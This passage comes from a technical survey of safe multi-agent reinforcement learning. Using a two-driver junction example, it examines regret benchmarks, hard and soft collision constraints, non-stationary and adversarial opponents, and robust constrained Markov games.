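At the junction, waiting stays 0.1 below the limit, so the fraction is 1/11. The worst-case policy does slightly better, earning 0.1 out of a possible 1.

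Another response is to compare the agent with a less demanding benchmark. *Cautious regret minimization* (Liakopoulos, Destounis and colleagues, 2019) uses a benchmark that must meet the budget over every window of K rounds, instead of only over the whole period. In the junction example, short windows exclude the driver who always goes, because that driver would be over the limit throughout the first half.

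According to *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025), later work moved to benchmarks that satisfy the constraint in every round. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) takes this approach for CMDPs and obtains regret and total violation that both grow as √K over K episodes, without a Slater condition. "Anytime" here means that the benchmark policy is feasible in every episode, which differs from the anytime constraints of McMahan and Zhu. Such a benchmark can be very weak. If the other driver always goes in even one episode, the benchmark driver may go at most 10% of the time in all of them.

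Most of this work differs from a Markov game in that the transition probabilities stay fixed, while the rewards, and sometimes the costs, may change arbitrarily. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) still assumes fixed transition probabilities, and also assumes that costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. Another driver affects the next state as well as the costs, so these results apply directly to the one-step junction but not to a road network.

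### Opponents that change the next state

Learning is much harder when an opponent can influence transitions, even without constraints. In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) study a learner that sees the state and its own payoffs but not the opponent's actions. They prove that over K episodes of length H, its regret against the best fixed policy can be of order min(√(2ᴴK), K), so the average regret may not fall until K is exponential in H.

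The hard case works like a combination lock. The learner makes H binary choices and receives the high reward only if every choice is right. The opponent randomises the states along the way so that they give no hint, so the learner has to guess the whole combination. With 20 steps, there are more than a million combinations. If the high reward is replaced by avoiding an accident, a safe policy exists but the learner can't find it in a reasonable time.

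Liu, Wang and Jin (2022), in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents*, prove a similar exponential bound even when the learner sees the opponent's actions. Their opponent picks one of only H policies at random at the start of each episode. The learner doesn't know which policy it is facing, so the policy acts like a hidden state. If the opponent reveals its policy after each episode, regret against the best policy based on the current state can grow as slowly as √K. Even then, no algorithm can achieve sublinear regret in polynomial time unless randomised algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently.

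The learner can do better by aiming for the minimax value, the value it could guarantee if it knew the game. Tian and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose total shortfall from this value grows as K^(2/3), however many actions the opponents have. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal √K-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games*, reduce this growth to √K. Their benchmark is also more demanding, because it is based only on the policies the opponent actually used. The bound holds even if the opponent sees the learner's policy before choosing its own, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

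These papers have no safety limits, but a learner can treat its cost as the payoff. It then keeps its average cost close to the lowest level it could guarantee, without seeing anyone else's actions. If a worst-case policy exists, that level is within the limit, so the average excess over the limit tends to zero against any opponent. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, the two bounds allow an average excess of 0.01 and 0.001. Because the learner only minimises cost, it makes no attempt to increase its reward.

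### What an average can hide

Suppose one driver always goes because the other has always waited. The other driver then starts going every time, and the first takes 100 episodes to notice. They collide 100 times, 90 more than the limit allows. Over 100,000 episodes the excess averages only 0.0009 per episode, and it has no effect on whether a guarantee on the long-run average holds.

Earlier safe crossings can even hide a later excess of collisions. If the first 900 crossings had no collisions, their total was 90 below the limit, which exactly cancels the later excess. A driver that watches only the running average could also use safe crossings to offset later collisions. After 1,000 safe crossings, it could collide 111 times in a row before the average rose above 0.1.

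*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) distinguishes soft constraints, which let safe episodes offset violations, from hard constraints, which don't. Under hard constraints, all 90 excess collisions count. But a bound on the total that grows as √K, where K is the number of episodes, still allows on the order of 1,000 excess collisions in a million episodes, and they could all happen in the same week.

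Running averages are also slow to detect a change. In an example from Liu, Luo and colleagues, an opponent causes no loss for the first K − K^(2/3) rounds and a loss of 1 in each remaining round. With a million rounds, the harmful phase lasts 10,000 rounds, and the running average is still only 0.01 when it ends. A learner can react faster by periodically discarding old data, but it then has to keep relearning what it discarded. For the earlier algorithm they analyse, restarting every W rounds adds a loss of about W from slow reactions and K/√W from relearning. The best compromise is W ≈ K^(2/3), which makes the total loss of order K^(2/3) too.

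No learning rule can remove the problem, because the agents choose at the same time. In any episode where a driver goes with probability above 0.1, the other driver can break the limit by going. To guarantee the limit in every episode against an arbitrary opponent, the driver has to use a worst-case policy each time.

### Opponents that change slowly

An agent may be willing to assume that the others don't change too much. Ding and Lavaei (2023), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, study a CMDP in which rewards, costs and transitions may all vary over M episodes. They define a total variation B as the sum of the changes between episodes, including changes in the optimal policy. Their algorithm restarts its estimates at regular intervals so that old data don't distort them for long.

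With finitely many states, and a policy in every episode that satisfies the constraint by a margin γ, the regret and the total violation are both at most of order

M^(2/3) B^(1/3) / γ,

with further factors for the size of the problem. The average violation is therefore proportional to (B/M)^(1/3). It becomes small when the total change is small compared with the number of episodes, and an environment that changes eight times as much has a bound twice as large.

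In the junction game, only the other driver's policy changes. A drift in its probability of going from 0.2 to 0.8 over training adds only 0.6 to the variation in cost. But two drivers who simultaneously play best responses can alternate between 0.2 and 0.5 forever, as they did earlier. Each then adds 0.3 to the other's variation in every episode, so the bound grows in proportion to M and no longer guarantees anything.

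The theorem also requires the agent to know B, or an upper bound on it, in advance. This is reasonable for weather or seasonal traffic, but less so for another learner, whose changes depend partly on what the agent does. A small B also doesn't prevent sudden harm, since the driver who switched once from always waiting to always going caused very little variation. Ding and Lavaei bound only the long-run violation, in which safe episodes can offset unsafe ones.

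Ordinary regret does not account for an opponent's reactions, because it compares the learner's reward with what another policy would have earned against the opponent's recorded behaviour. If the driver had always gone, the other driver might have learned to wait. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses policy regret, which does account for such reactions. Learning is again intractable in general, but the paper gives two algorithms with regret of order √T over T episodes for opponents that have limited memory and respond to similar policies in consistent ways. Parts of these algorithms are computationally inefficient.

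### Robust constrained games

A robust method assumes that the true model is in an uncertainty set around a nominal model, and optimises for the worst model in that set. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) applies this approach to one agent with uncertain transitions. The agent maximises its worst-case reward and must satisfy every constraint in the worst case. Strong duality generally fails here too, so the method works on the constrained problem directly instead of using multipliers.

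In a 2026 paper, Chang and colleagues extended this approach to several agents. They describe their robust constrained Markov games as the first multi-agent framework to combine adversarial transitions and cost limits. Their solution concept is a robust and feasible Nash equilibrium. They compute a relaxed version based on an upper bound, which has a solution by Kakutani's theorem. Between multiplier updates, their decentralised algorithm plans for the worst transitions. Its results in a grid world were consistent with the theory.

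The uncertainty in this framework is about the transitions. *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) defines a standard robust Nash equilibrium as one in which each agent takes the other agents' current policies as given and plans for the worst case only in the transitions. Such an equilibrium can protect a car against a slippery road but not against another driver who starts to take more risks.

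Two other approaches treat the other agents' behaviour as part of the uncertainty, though neither addresses cost limits. *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lets the uncertainty set depend on the other agents' policies as well as on the environment. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025), each player prepares for the worst deviation within a set around the opponents' equilibrium strategies.

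### Does a learning opponent stay inside the set?

The same idea works for the collision limit. If the other driver currently goes with probability 0.316, and a cautious driver prepares for any probability up to 0.1 higher, the cautious driver goes with probability 0.1/0.416, or about 0.24. A margin of zero gives the equilibrium policy, and a margin of 0.684 covers every possible opponent and gives the worst-case policy.

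If the other driver ignores the limit and learns to go every time, it leaves the set, and the chance of a collision rises to 0.24. If it respects the limit but otherwise pursues its own reward, it learns to use the room the cautious driver has left and raises its own probability of going to 0.1/0.24, or 0.416. This is exactly the edge of the set, so the limit still holds, but with no margin.

The cautious driver might respond by centring a new set on 0.416. It then goes with probability 0.194, and the other driver moves up to 0.516. If they continue like this, after seven rounds the other driver always goes and the cautious driver is left with its worst-case policy. The limit holds after every round, but the cautious driver's reward falls from 0.316 to 0.1.

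The outcome is much better if both drivers keep a margin of 0.1. If one driver goes with probability q, the other then goes with probability 0.1/(q + 0.1), or 0.1 if q is above 0.9. The unequal equilibria disappear, and the only pair of policies that neither driver would change has each going with probability about 0.27, which gives a collision probability of 0.073.

The drivers also reach this point when they update at the same time, whereas without a margin their simultaneous best responses cycled. Starting from 0.2, their probabilities move to 0.333, 0.231 and 0.302 before settling. The first move raises the chance of a collision to 0.111, slightly over the limit, because each driver's probability changed by more than the 0.1 that the other had prepared for. Later moves get smaller, and only the second, at 0.102, exceeds the margin. It causes no violation because both drivers become more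 likely to wait.

Neither driver needs advance notice of the other's policy changes, but both must choose to leave a margin. If one driver drops its margin while the other keeps recentring, it can push the other aside until it always goes. Each driver therefore has a reason to drop its margin first.
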